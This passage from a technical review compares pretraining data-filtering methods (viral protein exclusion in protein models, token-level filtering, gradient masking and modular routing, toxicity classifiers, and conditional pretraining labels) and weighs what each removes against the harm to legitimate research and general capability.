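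Contact prediction on non-viral proteins improved slightly, by 0.73 points at 650 million parameters and 0.60 at 3 billion. These gains are statistically significant across proteins, but they probably don't mean that viral data harm a model, because differences between training runs could easily be this large. At 650 million parameters, the changes under the four filters ranged from −0.57 to +0.73 points, with no obvious reason why one filter should help and another hurt.

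An average over non-viral proteins could hide worse performance on those that most resemble viral ones. The broadest filter removed about 1.9 million of these relatives, which is more than four times the number of viral proteins and about 4% of the non-viral data. On a larger test set that counted the relatives as non-viral, this filter raised the 650-million-parameter model's non-viral loss by 0.002 nats. If the relatives are equally common in that test set and account for the entire rise, the model's loss on them rose by about 0.05 nats, a third of the increase on viral proteins. The filter therefore probably harmed performance much less on the relatives than on viral proteins, although the team didn't report a separate score for the relatives.

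### Which virologists would lose most?

Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the rise in loss on viral proteins at 3 billion parameters. By a rough calculation from the published figures, loss rose by about 0.7 nats on retroviral proteins and 0.05 nats on other viral proteins. Retroviruses make up 18% of the viral test set but only 3% of the viral proteins removed, so the average rise of 0.173 nats overstates the rise for a typical viral protein.

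The unfiltered model also predicted retroviral proteins best. Its loss on them was 1.05 nats, equivalent to choosing among about three equally likely residues, compared with 1.64 nats, or about five residues, for the next-best family. In general, the better the unfiltered model did on a family, the more filtering hurt performance on it. Protein models tend to be weak on viruses to begin with. In *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models*, Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) found that ESM models represent viral proteins less well than cellular ones, and that larger models improve on some viral families more than others.

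For mutation prediction at 3 billion parameters, the average correlation fell by 0.342 on the six retroviral scans but by only 0.018 on nine scans from the family that includes influenza. It fell by 0.294 on the family that includes dengue and Zika, but with only three scans this could be chance. The average drop across all 31 scans was 0.124, or about 0.07 without the retroviruses.

A laboratory working on HIV vaccines or HIV drug resistance would therefore lose the most from a filtered model, while one working on influenza vaccines would lose very little. But if a future model learned influenza proteins as well as this one learned retroviral proteins, removing them from the training data would probably do similar damage. Longer training may also increase the damage, because the gap between filtered and unfiltered models on viral proteins was still widening when Maiwald and colleagues stopped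 training.

The filter also did the least harm to knowledge of some of the viruses that most worry biosecurity officials. At 650 million parameters, loss rose by 0.361 nats on human-infecting viruses that aren't on the official lists of dangerous pathogens the team used, by 0.070 nats on the listed viruses, and by 0.008 nats on influenza A, which the team tested separately. This test suggests that removing all viral proteins costs a model much more knowledge useful for HIV research than knowledge of the listed pathogens.

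In the two largest models, filtering also hurt predictions of fitness, such as how well a mutated virus replicates, more than predictions of whether a mutated protein stays folded. Stability depends on physical properties that viral proteins share with others, so a model can learn much about it from non-viral proteins. Filtering may therefore hinder efforts to stabilise a vaccine protein less than efforts to forecast which variants will spread. However, the collection has only six stability scans of viral proteins.

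Virologists who have the removed sequences may be able to recover the lost capability by training the filtered models further on them. The team restored most of it this way at modest expense. This limits the harm to legitimate research but also weakens the filter as a safeguard.

### What the exclusions cost ESM3-open and Evo 2

EvolutionaryScale's researchers had already made a similar comparison for a released model. The supplement to *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes two lists they used to filter the data for ESM3-open. One contained about four million sequences found almost exclusively in viruses. The other contained proteins from organisms on the US government's list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, including 147,000 non-viral sequences. The researchers removed the 10.6 million training sequences that closely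 matched either list. EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* lists 2.78 billion natural proteins in the training data, so the filter removed roughly 0.4%.

The team compared ESM3-open, which has 1.4 billion parameters, with an unfiltered model trained with the same amount of computation.

| Test | Unfiltered | ESM3-open |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation prediction, 28 viral scans (correlation) | 0.28 | 0.17 |
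| Mutation prediction, 189 non-viral scans (correlation) | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Structure prediction, viral proteins (score from 0 to 1) | 0.60 | 0.56 |

The drop of 0.11 on viral mutations is close to the 0.124 that Maiwald and colleagues found at 3 billion parameters, and both studies found a change of about 0.01 or less on other proteins, despite using different model designs and filters. Hayes and colleagues also report a very slight drop in predicting the structures of proteins in general. ESM3-open scored 0.17, about the same as BLOSUM62, a fixed table of how often evolution swaps one amino acid for another. The filtered model therefore retained almost nothing specific to the viral families in the test.

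At this model size, many virologists could avoid this loss by using EVMutation, an older statistical model that learns from an alignment of one protein's relatives. It predicted viral mutations better than even the unfiltered version of ESM3-open. Filtering would cause a greater loss for virologists if unfiltered protein models overtook such tools.

Users can prompt ESM3-open with keywords for a protein's function. The developers also deleted 9,462 of the 68,103 keywords (14%) because of links to viruses or toxins, but kept general terms that also describe harmless proteins. The deletion limits what users can request, separately from any effect on what the model learned from sequences.

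It is harder to determine what Evo 2 lost. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues (2025), in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, trained versions with 7 billion and 40 billion parameters on DNA from across the tree of life. They kept phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, but excluded other viruses. The model had high perplexity on the excluded viruses, and its predictions did not correlate with the measured effects of mutations in proteins from human viruses. It did about as well as leading protein models of a comparable type on bacterial and human proteins, which makes a large general loss of capability unlikely.

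But Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the exclusion. If an unfiltered Evo 2 had also been poor at predicting viral mutations, virologists would have lost less to the filter than the zero correlation suggests. The exclusion also covers viruses of crops and livestock, so it is broader than it needs to be to address fears of human pandemics.

Making a model larger probably won't compensate for missing viral data. In *ViroBench*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 66 DNA and RNA models on viral tasks such as identifying a virus from a fragment of its genome and predicting its host, both of which disease surveillance requires. They found that the range of species in the training data mattered more than the number of parameters. When they retrained a small model on more diverse data, it did 67.5% better than the original. More than half of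 the 66 were trained without viral sequences, so many models would be poor choices for this work even if no developer filtered for safety.

### Why the boundary is cleaner than in web text

Protein databases label each sequence with the organism it came from, so Maiwald and colleagues could select viral proteins by label. They didn't have to judge what each document was about, as a developer filtering web pages does, or rely on a blocklist of ambiguous words or a classifier that can mistake unrelated text for virology. Removing a protein record also discards no unrelated material, because each record is a single protein, while a web page may contain both harmless and dangerous material.

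Protein models also seem to transfer less knowledge between subjects than text models do. Removing only the virus families that infect humans or other eukaryotes made the 650-million-parameter model worse mainly on those families and hardly at all on the rest. A developer could therefore exclude human viruses and still offer a useful model to people who study phages, including those developing phage treatments for bacterial infections.

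Viral and non-viral data can't be separated perfectly, because viruses and their hosts have exchanged genes throughout evolution. In the smallest models, also removing the non-viral relatives of viral proteins made no measurable difference. At 3 billion parameters, filtering increased viral loss by 0.173 nats when those relatives were kept and by 0.259 nats when they were removed too. A larger model can evidently learn about viruses from similar proteins in cells. To prevent this, a developer has to remove many more non-viral sequences, which could make the model less useful for other research.

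The good results also depend on what the developers wanted the model to forget. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove dangerous biology from web text while keeping ordinary virology and medicine, and most of the difficulty was in separating them. The broad protein filters put all of virology in the forget domain, so making a model less useful for HIV research counts as success. The experiments show that a model can lose its knowledge of viruses without getting noticeably worse at other proteins, but not that a filter can remove what is dangerous about viruses and keep what vaccine researchers need.

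## Can more precise removal lower the cost?

A filter that removes whole documents also removes the harmless text in them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured this effect with medicine as the target. Their document classifier flagged 18% of the documents in FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. It must also have cleared many documents with medical tokens, because about 77% of all documents had at least one.

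O'Brien and colleagues' two-stage filter reduces the waste by choosing documents more carefully, but it still keeps or removes whole documents. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to learn much about weapons, so the researchers used medicine as the forget domain and biology as the closest part of the retain domain. They classed anything useful in a clinic as medical, including symptoms, treatments, physiology, immunology and virology, but not public health or psychiatry. Because the forget domain includes all of virology, as it did for the broad protein filters, the experiment tests only whether a filter can spare neighbouring subjects.

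### Labelling single tokens

Labelled documents are easy to find or make, but labelled tokens are not. Rathi and Radford produced them with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks down a language model's internal numbers into recognisable parts. If $h$ is the list of numbers that represents one token, the autoencoder approximates it as

$$h \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j,$$

where $b$ is a constant, $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, and $a_j$ is the feature's activation, or how strongly it is present. Training keeps nearly all the activations at zero, so a few features have to account for each token, and many features end up responding to one recognisable subject.

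The researchers used an existing autoencoder with about 16,000 features, made for Google's Gemma 2 9B. One Claude model described each feature in words, and another picked out the medical descriptions. Discarding unreliable descriptions left 600 medical features. The researchers labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features were activated four or more standard deviations above their average. They then extended the label to adjacent tokens with any medical activation, and repeated this until no more tokens qualified. The aim was to label all of "insert the catheter", even though only "catheter" is a medical word.

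Running a 9-billion-parameter model over a whole corpus would take too much computation, so the researchers used the labels to train a classifier that needs less. A word like "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program, and the words that show which is meant can come before or after it. The classifier therefore combines two small language models, one reading forwards and one backwards, with a simple probe on their activations. Its F1 score on web pages was 0.89, compared with 0.81 for a probe on a larger general-purpose model. By a rough count of operations, running the classifier takes less than a tenth of the computation needed to train the 1.8-billion-parameter model.

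### How much harmless knowledge token filtering saves

Rathi and Radford tried two ways of treating a flagged token. In loss masking, the model reads the token but is not trained to predict it, as in the earlier experiment that excluded toxic tokens from the loss. Removal also replaces the token with a marker meaning "hidden". Masking keeps sentences intact, but the model can still learn something about medical words from the surrounding text. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps.

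The researchers varied the thresholds for token and document filtering so that each method removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens, and trained a 521-million-parameter model at each setting. Among models with the same loss on medical papers, the token-filtered ones had a lower loss on biology papers, so they had lost less biology knowledge for the same reduction in medical knowledge.

Token filtering and document filtering both left 1.8-billion-parameter models near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered scores on MMLU's biology questions and had no visible effect on other subjects. The document-filtered model did about as well on the retained subjects but had somewhat more medical knowledge.

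The token-filtered models also did badly when they answered health questions in their own words. A Claude model judged their answers correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's. One model blamed bullying, peer pressure and social media when asked how adults get botulism. Another described a cold as a lack of heat when asked how to tell a cold from Covid, apparently because it had kept only the temperature sense of the word. In a single training run, filtering made answers to general instructions very slightly worse.

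Glarou and Jaggi (2026) reran token filtering as a baseline for their own method, DETER. DETER filters out medical documents, then at regular intervals uses some of them to make the model worse at predicting medical text. The table shows how each method changed the loss of a model with about a billion parameters, compared with no filtering. For biology and medicine, the loss is measured on the correct answers to exam questions.

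| Method | General web text | Biology answers | Medical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filter | −0.02 | +0.44 | +1.27 |
| Token filter | +0.06 | +1.01 | +3.04 |
| DETER | +0.01 | +0.59 | +4.09 |

The document filter slightly lowered the loss on general text. Its model used the whole training budget on the kind of document that passes the filter, and the test text was of that kind too. Token filtering raised the general loss by 0.06 in the largest model and by 0.02 to 0.03 in the three smaller ones, where it removed 15% of tokens instead of 20%. DETER raised the general loss by 0.01 to 0.04 across the four sizes.

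Token filtering probably reduces capability partly because it wastes some training. A hidden token still takes up a place in the text, so the model has fewer tokens to learn from in the same number of steps. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, learning from a fifth fewer tokens would raise this model's loss by about 0.03, half the increase Glarou and Jaggi found. A developer with plenty of spare text can avoid this waste by replacing whole flagged documents instead. If text is scarce, token filtering has the advantage because it keeps the harmless half of each flagged document.

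The rerun's biology figures are less favourable to token filtering than Rathi and Radford's. For each point of increase in medical loss, biology loss rose by 0.35 points with the document filter and 0.33 with the token filter, and the ratios were almost as close at the other three sizes. The rerun therefore gives little independent support for the claim that token filtering spares neighbouring subjects, though it doesn't contradict the earlier result. The token filter removed far more medical knowledge, and a document filter strict enough to remove as much might have done much more damage to biology.

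### What changes as models grow

Rathi and Radford express the loss of medical knowledge as a compute slowdown. They first trained a series of unfiltered models of increasing size and recorded how medical loss fell as computation rose. For each filtered model, they then worked out how little computation an unfiltered model would have needed to reach the same medical loss. If the filtered model used $C_f$ and the equivalent unfiltered model would have used $C_u$, the slowdown is

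$$S = \frac{C_f}{C_u}.$$

For the largest model, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal. The training text grew in proportion to the number of parameters, so computation grew with the square of model size. A slowdown of 30 therefore makes the model equivalent, for medical purposes, to an unfiltered model about $\sqrt{30} \approx 5.5$ times smaller, with about 330 million parameters. A slowdown of 7,000 makes it equivalent to one about 84 times smaller, with about 22 million.

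The smallest model in the series had 61 million parameters, so the second figure must come from extending the trend beyond the trained models. Its exact size is uncertain, but the gap between the two kinds of filter is too wide for this uncertainty to matter much. Loss also falls slowly as computation rises, so a small increase in loss can correspond to a large slowdown.

The slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filter, just as removing viral proteins did more damage in larger protein models. This is good for safety, but a developer also needs to know whether the harm to other capabilities grows. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) covers the widest range of model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The training data combined general web text, code and scientific papers with small amounts of text on four specialist subjects: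 virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The filtered models were trained with the virology text but without the other three subjects.

As model size increased, the filtered models fell further behind the unfiltered ones on the removed subjects but stayed close on general text and virology. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn the general structure of language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger models also learn the details of a subject, which they can get only from text about it.

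General performance stayed stable, which is encouraging, but the specialist text was only 1% as large as the general text, so removing most of it could hardly have hurt general performance much. The researchers also trained only one model of each kind at 2 and 5 billion parameters. Filtering a fifth of the corpus, as in the medical experiments, might hurt performance more as models get larger, and this experiment couldn't detect that.

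Filtering might also stop getting more effective. Rathi and Radford warn that sufficiently capable models might learn a subject from the few passages that a filter misses, or from examples in a prompt. A developer may then have to filter more aggressively, which removes more harmless text.

### Noisy labels

Token filtering relies on a classifier that makes mistakes. Rathi and Radford tested how much these matter by flipping some of its labels at random before filtering. If the classifier's accuracy is $a$ and the chance of flipping each label is $r$, the new error rate is

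$$e = 1 - a(1-r) - (1-a)r.$$

The second subtraction accounts for wrong labels that become right when flipped. With an accuracy of 0.89, flipping a tenth of the labels raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%.

The first extra errors greatly reduced the slowdown on medical text, and further errors had less and less effect. These errors were random flips, which scatter missed medical tokens evenly through the corpus, but a real classifier tends to fail on particular kinds of text. It might miss most passages about one disease while catching nearly all those about another. The experiment shows that filtering is sensitive to errors, but a real classifier with the same error rate could therefore do better or worse.

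A developer with a poor classifier can lower its threshold so that it misses less. The researchers found that this restored much of the filtering's effect on medicine, especially in larger models, which can learn the retained subjects from the remaining data. But performance on non-medical text also fell, which is the loss that token filtering was supposed to reduce.

Coarse labels hurt the classifiers less than random errors did. Rathi and Radford also trained token classifiers by giving every token the label of the sentence or document it came from, and these were only slightly worse as filters. A developer could so use this method for subjects where an autoencoder has no suitable features, as long as someone can judge whether a document is about the subject.

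### Can the model still refuse?

Models trained without toxic text become worse at recognising it, so a model trained without medical text might also be worse at recognising medical questions, and therefore at refusing them. To check this, Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested them on new questions of both kinds.

The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but was no more likely to refuse ordinary ones. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model did badly, refusing ordinary questions nearly as often as health questions.

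Rathi and Radford's explanation is that a model can recognise a removed subject by its unfamiliar words. A model couldn't recognise toxicity this way, because an insult can consist entirely of words it has seen many times in harmless text. Document filtering may have done worse because it leaves scattered medical words in the corpus, which blurs the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar words.

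If the explanation is right, the model should also struggle to tell one removed subject from another. This was true of the 61-million-parameter models. Probes on the token-filtered models separated medical from non-medical text about as well as probes on the unfiltered model, but were substantially worse at separating neurology from infectious disease. A developer could probably train such a model to refuse all medical questions, but probably not to refuse questions about infections while still answering ones about epilepsy. This is a further drawback of filtering, though a small one if the model knows too little to be useful on either subject.

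### Confining the knowledge to removable parameters

Developers could also keep the hazardous text in the corpus but confine what the model learns from it to a small set of parameters, then delete those parameters after training. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues did this with selective gradient masking in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). A gradient is the set of adjustments that a batch of text would make to the model's parameters. Masking sets some of those adjustments to zero, so the batch can't change the corresponding parameters.

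Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. They reserved a small part of each layer for biology, including 64 of the layer's 4,096 hidden units, and treated three groups of articles differently.

| Articles | Reserved parameters while the model reads | Parameters that the text can change |
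|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | On | Reserved only |
| A random tenth of the other articles | Off | All except the reserved ones |
| The rest of the other articles | On | All |

The first group trains the reserved parameters on biology. The second trains the model to work without those parameters, so that deleting them later does little damage. The third can include biology that the labels missed, such as a passage about an enzyme in an article on brewing. Once the reserved parameters have specialised, such passages tend to change them more than text on other subjects does. Deleting the parameters therefore also removes much of what the model learned from unlabelled biology.

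In a separate test, the researchers trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the content to remove. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After deletion, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. The proportion was lower in larger models, though the largest had only 64 million parameters. If this result holds for models large enough to be useful, developers could keep borderline documents in the corpus. With a filter, they have to either remove those documents and lose harmless knowledge or keep them and retain hazardous knowledge.

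Shilov and colleagues tried to remove biology knowledge with gradient masking, a weak filter that removed only biology articles, and a strict filter that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science. They averaged the results over three runs. Gradient masking removed the most biology knowledge. Its final loss on the other three subjects was between those of the two filters, so it preserved more knowledge of them than the strict filter and less than the weak one.

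On general subjects such as history and culture, gradient masking did worse than either filter. The paper gives the gap between gradient masking and the unfiltered model as 5% of training computation in one place and 6% in another. Both filtered models had a slightly lower general loss than the unfiltered model, because they spent the same number of steps on less biology and more of everything else. The paper argues that gradient masking still offers the better trade-off, since its biology loss is higher at any given general loss. But that comparison uses checkpoints of the filtered models from before training finished. If both methods are trained to the end, filtering produces a better general model, while gradient masking removes biology more thoroughly.

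Roland and colleagues developed the idea into a method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). They add a small module to each layer for every specialist subject, such as virology. Text on virology always trains the virology module and sometimes the shared part of the model. General text always trains the shared part, occasionally with a random module switched on so that the shared part works with or without it. After training, a developer can switch each subject on or off separately.

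They measure performance with a compute ratio, the fraction of its training after which the unfiltered model had the same loss as the filtered one. A ratio of 1 means filtering did not reduce performance, and 0.95 means the filtered model is as good as the unfiltered one was 95% of the way through training.

| Data and model size | Measure | Filtering | GRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's stories, 26 million parameters | General performance | 0.96 | 0.94 |
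| Children's stories, 26 million parameters | Retained specialist subjects | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Realistic data, 800 million parameters, half of it labelled | Removed subjects (lower is better) | 0.85 | 0.60 |

With full labels on realistic data, filtering had a general compute ratio of 0.99 at 800 million parameters, and GRAM's ratio was similar. The 1% reduction from filtering is about the same as the share of text removed. GRAM therefore does little to reduce an already small loss of general capability, but it is much better than filtering at removing a subject when half the labels are missing.

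GRAM also lets a developer keep the removed knowledge for people who need it. Filtering takes five training runs to produce a general version and four versions that each keep one specialist subject, while GRAM produces all five in one run. A vaccine laboratory could use the version with virology switched on. Public users of an open-weight model wouldn't benefit, because the developer would have to delete the virology module before release, and those users would lose the same knowledge as with filtering.

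In a simpler method, the researchers trained a model on filtered text, then trained a small add-on, known as a LoRA adapter, for each removed subject. With complete labels, this nearly matched GRAM and filtering. But the adapters interfered with one another when several were on at once, and with half the labels missing, the method was no better than filtering at keeping the removed subjects out of the shared model.

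So far, both gradient methods have shown benefits mainly in loss. Shilov and colleagues' models were too small for meaningful tests of hazardous knowledge. Roland and colleagues don't know how post-training would affect the separation between modules, and they expect that some subjects may overlap too much for any method to separate.

### Distinguishing toxic text from text about harm

For toxic text, greater precision mostly means removing abusive pages while keeping pages that discuss abuse. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala et al., 2025) sorts web pages into three classes. Topical pages discuss harm, such as a history of riots or advice on preventing suicide, toxic pages promote or cause it, and safe pages do neither. The paper classed 2.1–4.1% of the text in its samples from web corpora as toxic and 3.4–10.6% as topical, so a filter that couldn't distinguish the two could remove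 several times as much text as necessary.

The Microsoft team wrote detailed instructions for GPT-4 Omni, an OpenAI model, and used its labels to train HarmFormer, a 149-million-parameter classifier small enough to run on a large corpus. They checked GPT-4 Omni's labels against those of human experts on 491 pages, but tested HarmFormer on pages that GPT-4 Omni had labelled. The table gives F1 scores for detecting toxic pages.

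| Kind of harm | GPT-4 Omni, against experts | HarmFormer, against GPT-4 Omni |
|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Misinformation and extremism | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Sexual content | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Illegal activities | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Self-harm | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| All toxic pages | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The overall scores are good, and Perspective scored only 0.63 against the same experts. But HarmFormer's 0.85 measures agreement with GPT-4 Omni, whose labels differed from the experts' on some pages, so its accuracy against the experts' labels may be lower. The test pages also contained an unusually large share of harmful text, so HarmFormer's precision would be lower on the open web.

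HarmFormer did worst on hate and violence, the subject of most toxicity filtering. By GPT-4 Omni's labels, about four in ten of the pages it flagged in this category were not toxic, and it missed more than half of the toxic pages. Many of the mistakenly flagged pages were reports that quoted hateful remarks without endorsing them. Removing such reports could still damage a model's ability to identify toxicity, which seems to depend partly on seeing abuse in context.

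Mendu and colleagues list their classification scheme, classifiers and tests as contributions, but not a model pretrained on the filtered text, so their work doesn't show that separating harmful text from discussion of harm preserves any capability. The closest evidence is the OLMo-1B experiment with toxic Reddit sentences, but it didn't make this distinction.

A direct test would compare three models: one trained without toxic pages, one trained without toxic or topical pages, and one trained without toxic pages or a random set of safe pages as large as the topical set. The third model controls for the amount of text removed. If separating toxic from topical pages preserves capability, the second model should be worse than the third at recognising abuse and answering questions about subjects such as suicide prevention.

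## Does labelling harmful text instead of removing it avoid the cost?

Conditional pretraining keeps harmful text in the corpus, labels it, and relies on the label to stop the model from imitating it. In the main experiments, models trained this way wrote far less toxic text and did about as well as ordinary models on general tests. There is much less evidence that labelling preserves the abilities that filtering harms most, such as recognising abuse and understanding minority dialects. Labelling also leaves hazardous knowledge in the model.

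### How the labels work

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared labelling with filtering and several other methods. They split each document $x$ into segments $x^1,\dots,x^n$, which were sentences in ordinary text and lines in code. A program gave each segment a score $R(x^i)$, with higher scores for more acceptable text. They then put a marker $c^i$ before each segment, "good" if its score was at least a threshold $t$ and "bad" otherwise.

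The model trains as usual on the marked text. It learns to maximise

$$\log p(c^1,x^1,\dots,c^n,x^n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\log p(c^i \mid \text{earlier text}) + \log p(x^i \mid \text{earlier text}, c^i)\Big].$$

The second term trains the model on what kind of text follows each marker. The developer then generates text by starting with the "good" marker. For ordinary text, the team also stopped the model from writing either marker, so it couldn't switch to "bad" halfway through.

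For toxicity, $R$ is the negative of the toxicity probability given by Detoxify, an open classifier trained on labelled online comments. The sentences and scores below are invented, but the threshold of −0.00056 is apparently the one the team used.

| Sentence | Probability of toxicity | $R$ | Marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council met on Tuesday. | 0.0003 | −0.0003 | good |
| "The mayor is a brainless pig," a man shouted. | 0.97 | −0.97 | bad |
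| Her deputy asked him to leave. | 0.0004 | −0.0004 | good |

A document filter might remove all three sentences. With labels, the model still trains on the insult and the reaction to it, but learns that insults follow the "bad" marker. Suppose 5% of the sentences in such reports are marked "bad", and the chance of an insult is 0.4 after "bad" and 0.001 after "good". A model trained without labels would produce an insult with probability $0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.4 \approx 0.021$. Giving the labelled model the "good" marker reduces this to 0.001, about a twentieth.

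### Labelling compared with filtering

Korbak and colleagues used models with 124 million parameters and 3.32 billion tokens of training text, which is small even for this field. They tried to suppress toxic language, personal information, and Python code that breaks PEP 8, the usual style guide. For the first two, they trained on 1.95 million documents from the Pile, and for the third, on 1.5 million Python files. They compared six ways of training.

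| Method | Treatment of low-scoring text |
|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | The same as any other text |
| Filtering | Documents with a low average score are removed, and the rest repeated to fill the token budget |
| Conditional pretraining | Each low-scoring segment follows a "bad" marker |
| Unlikelihood | The model learns to make the segment's tokens less probable |
| Reward-weighted regression | The segment counts for less in training |
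| Advantage-weighted regression | As above, but the weight depends on how the score compares with the model's own forecast of it |

As a general measure of capability, the team calculated how far each model's predictions diverged from those of GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model. They had GPT-3 write $N = 4{,}096$ short texts $y_1,\dots,y_N$ and computed

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{p_{\text{GPT-3}}(y_k)}{p(y_k)},$$

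where $p$ is the small model's probability. A low value means that the small model finds GPT-3's writing nearly as probable as GPT-3 does. For code, they used Codex, OpenAI's programming model, instead. The measure is slightly unfair to safer models, because GPT-3 writes some toxic text and a model that avoids such text will find it improbable.

Labelling still reduced the average toxicity of the model's output from 0.0141 to 0.0011, and no other method produced less toxic output or diverged less from GPT-3. Across the three targets, it was the only method that was never beaten on both measures at once. Filtering was the best or second-best method at suppressing unwanted text, but it increased the divergence more than any other method for personal information and code style.

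The definition of personal information probably explains much of that loss of capability. The detection program counted the names of people, places and organisations as well as phone numbers and email addresses. A filter based on those counts must discard a lot of news, history and biography. Labelling marks the same sentences as "bad" but still lets the model learn from them.

The team also finetuned the models on eight tasks from GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests that include judging whether a sentence is grammatical and whether one sentence implies another. The table gives average scores.

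| Method | Toxicity | Personal information |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional pretraining | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 | 70.1 |

For toxicity, labelling beat filtering by 0.4 points on average. That is too little to mean much, because repeating the finetuning alone changed these averages by about half a point, and the team didn't repeat the pretraining. Nearly half of the filtered model's deficit against ordinary pretraining came from one grammar test. Labelling had a clearer advantage on LAMBADA, where it slightly exceeded ordinary pretraining while filtering lowered accuracy. But LAMBADA scores also moved by several points in O'Brien and colleagues' biology experiment, for reasons that had little to do with comprehension.

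Labelling did worse on code. It lowered performance on HumanEval, which tests whether a model can write working programs, and had no advantage over filtering. When the models had 100 attempts at each problem, filtering was the only method that matched ordinary pretraining. The test setup may have contributed, because the training files had a marker before almost every line, but in the test the model received a single "good" marker and couldn't write any more markers itself.

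Korbak and colleagues labelled individual sentences but filtered whole documents, so some of labelling's advantage may come from its precision. Soldaini and colleagues deleted only the toxic sentences from Dolma, and their models improved. A fairer test would compare labelling a sentence with deleting it.

Labelling worked better when used throughout pretraining than when added partway through. The team took ordinary models halfway through training and used labels for the rest. For personal information, the lowest rate this achieved was 0.0018 detected items per character, compared with 0.0013 for a model trained with labels from the start. Adding labels with only a tenth of the training left gave even worse results. A developer who wants the full benefit therefore has to score the entire corpus before training, just as for filtering. The team argue that this takes little compute because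 the scoring model can be much smaller than the model being trained.

### The threshold

The team tried several thresholds for both labelling and filtering, and chose those that best combined clean output with small divergence from GPT-3. For toxicity, a sentence apparently counted as "bad" if Detoxify gave it more than a 0.056% chance of being toxic. Many of those sentences must have been harmless, so "good" was closer to "unusually clean" than to "not abusive". For personal information and code style, the threshold was zero, so a single detected name or style error made a segment "bad".

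A strict filter would remove a great deal of useful text. With labels, a stricter threshold leaves less text marked "good", but the model still learns grammar and facts from the rest. Developers can therefore set a stricter threshold for labels than for a filter, but only up to a point, because the model needs enough text marked "good" to learn to write well after that marker.

### Why some text should stay unlabelled

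Korbak and colleagues noticed that labelling every sentence slightly reduced the model's capability, which they measured by its divergence from GPT-3. Text from GPT-3 has no labels, so it is unfamiliar to a model trained only on labelled text. Leaving a random 1% of sentences unlabelled slightly reduced the divergence and made almost no difference to how well the labels worked.

Google used a similar method in PaLM 2, a large language model released in 2023. According to Korbak and colleagues, its developers got good results on toxicity by adding control tokens (markers like those above) to only a fraction of the pretraining data. This is evidence that the method is practical in a commercial model. However, Soldaini and colleagues note that Google identified toxic text with Perspective but didn't report the threshold, the length of text it scored, or enough about the control tokens for anyone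 to reproduce the method.

In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues at NVIDIA (2023) tested labels on models with up to 8.3 billion parameters. They split their corpus into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each with Perspective. About 4% scored 0.5 or more and counted as toxic, and 35% scored below 0.1 and counted as non-toxic. They left the rest unlabelled.

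They tried two kinds of label. One was a number, "toxicity: 0.5" for toxic samples and "toxicity: 0.1" for non-toxic ones, and the other was a plain English sentence, such as "This is a non-toxic post." With both kinds, they labelled 90% of the toxic samples. They labelled half of the non-toxic samples when using numbers and 90% when using sentences. Between 65% and 79% of the corpus therefore had no label. For comparison, they also trained models on filtered data, replacing each toxic sample with a non-toxic one to keep the amount of text the same.

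The table shows results for models trained on 150 million samples, or about 300 billion tokens. Toxic output is the percentage of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. The benchmarks are five tests of common sense, inference and word prediction.

| Parameters | Training data | Toxic output, no label in prompt | Toxic output, non-toxic label in prompt | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
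| 1.3 billion | Ordinary | 37 | – | 54.4 |
| 1.3 billion | Filtered | 31 | – | 54.5 |
| 1.3 billion | Number labels | 34 | 16 | 53.9 |
| 1.3 billion | Sentence labels | 34 | 14 | 53.7 |
| 8.3 billion | Ordinary | 35 | – | 64.9 |
| 8.3 billion | Filtered | 28 | – | 64.8 |
| 8.3 billion | Sentence labels | 30 | 11 | 65.3 |

Labelling reduced toxic output much more than filtering did, but only when the prompt included a label. Without one, the labelled models produced more toxic text than the filtered ones. Average benchmark scores hardly differed. Sentence labels appeared to lower them slightly at 1.3 billion parameters and raise them slightly at 8.3 billion, which looks like noise.

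Filtering did not reduce benchmark performance here either, so there was almost no loss on general tests for labelling to avoid. That may be because the filter removed so little text and the team replaced it. When the team trained a 357-million-parameter model after removing 2.5% of documents without replacing them, its benchmark average fell by 1%.

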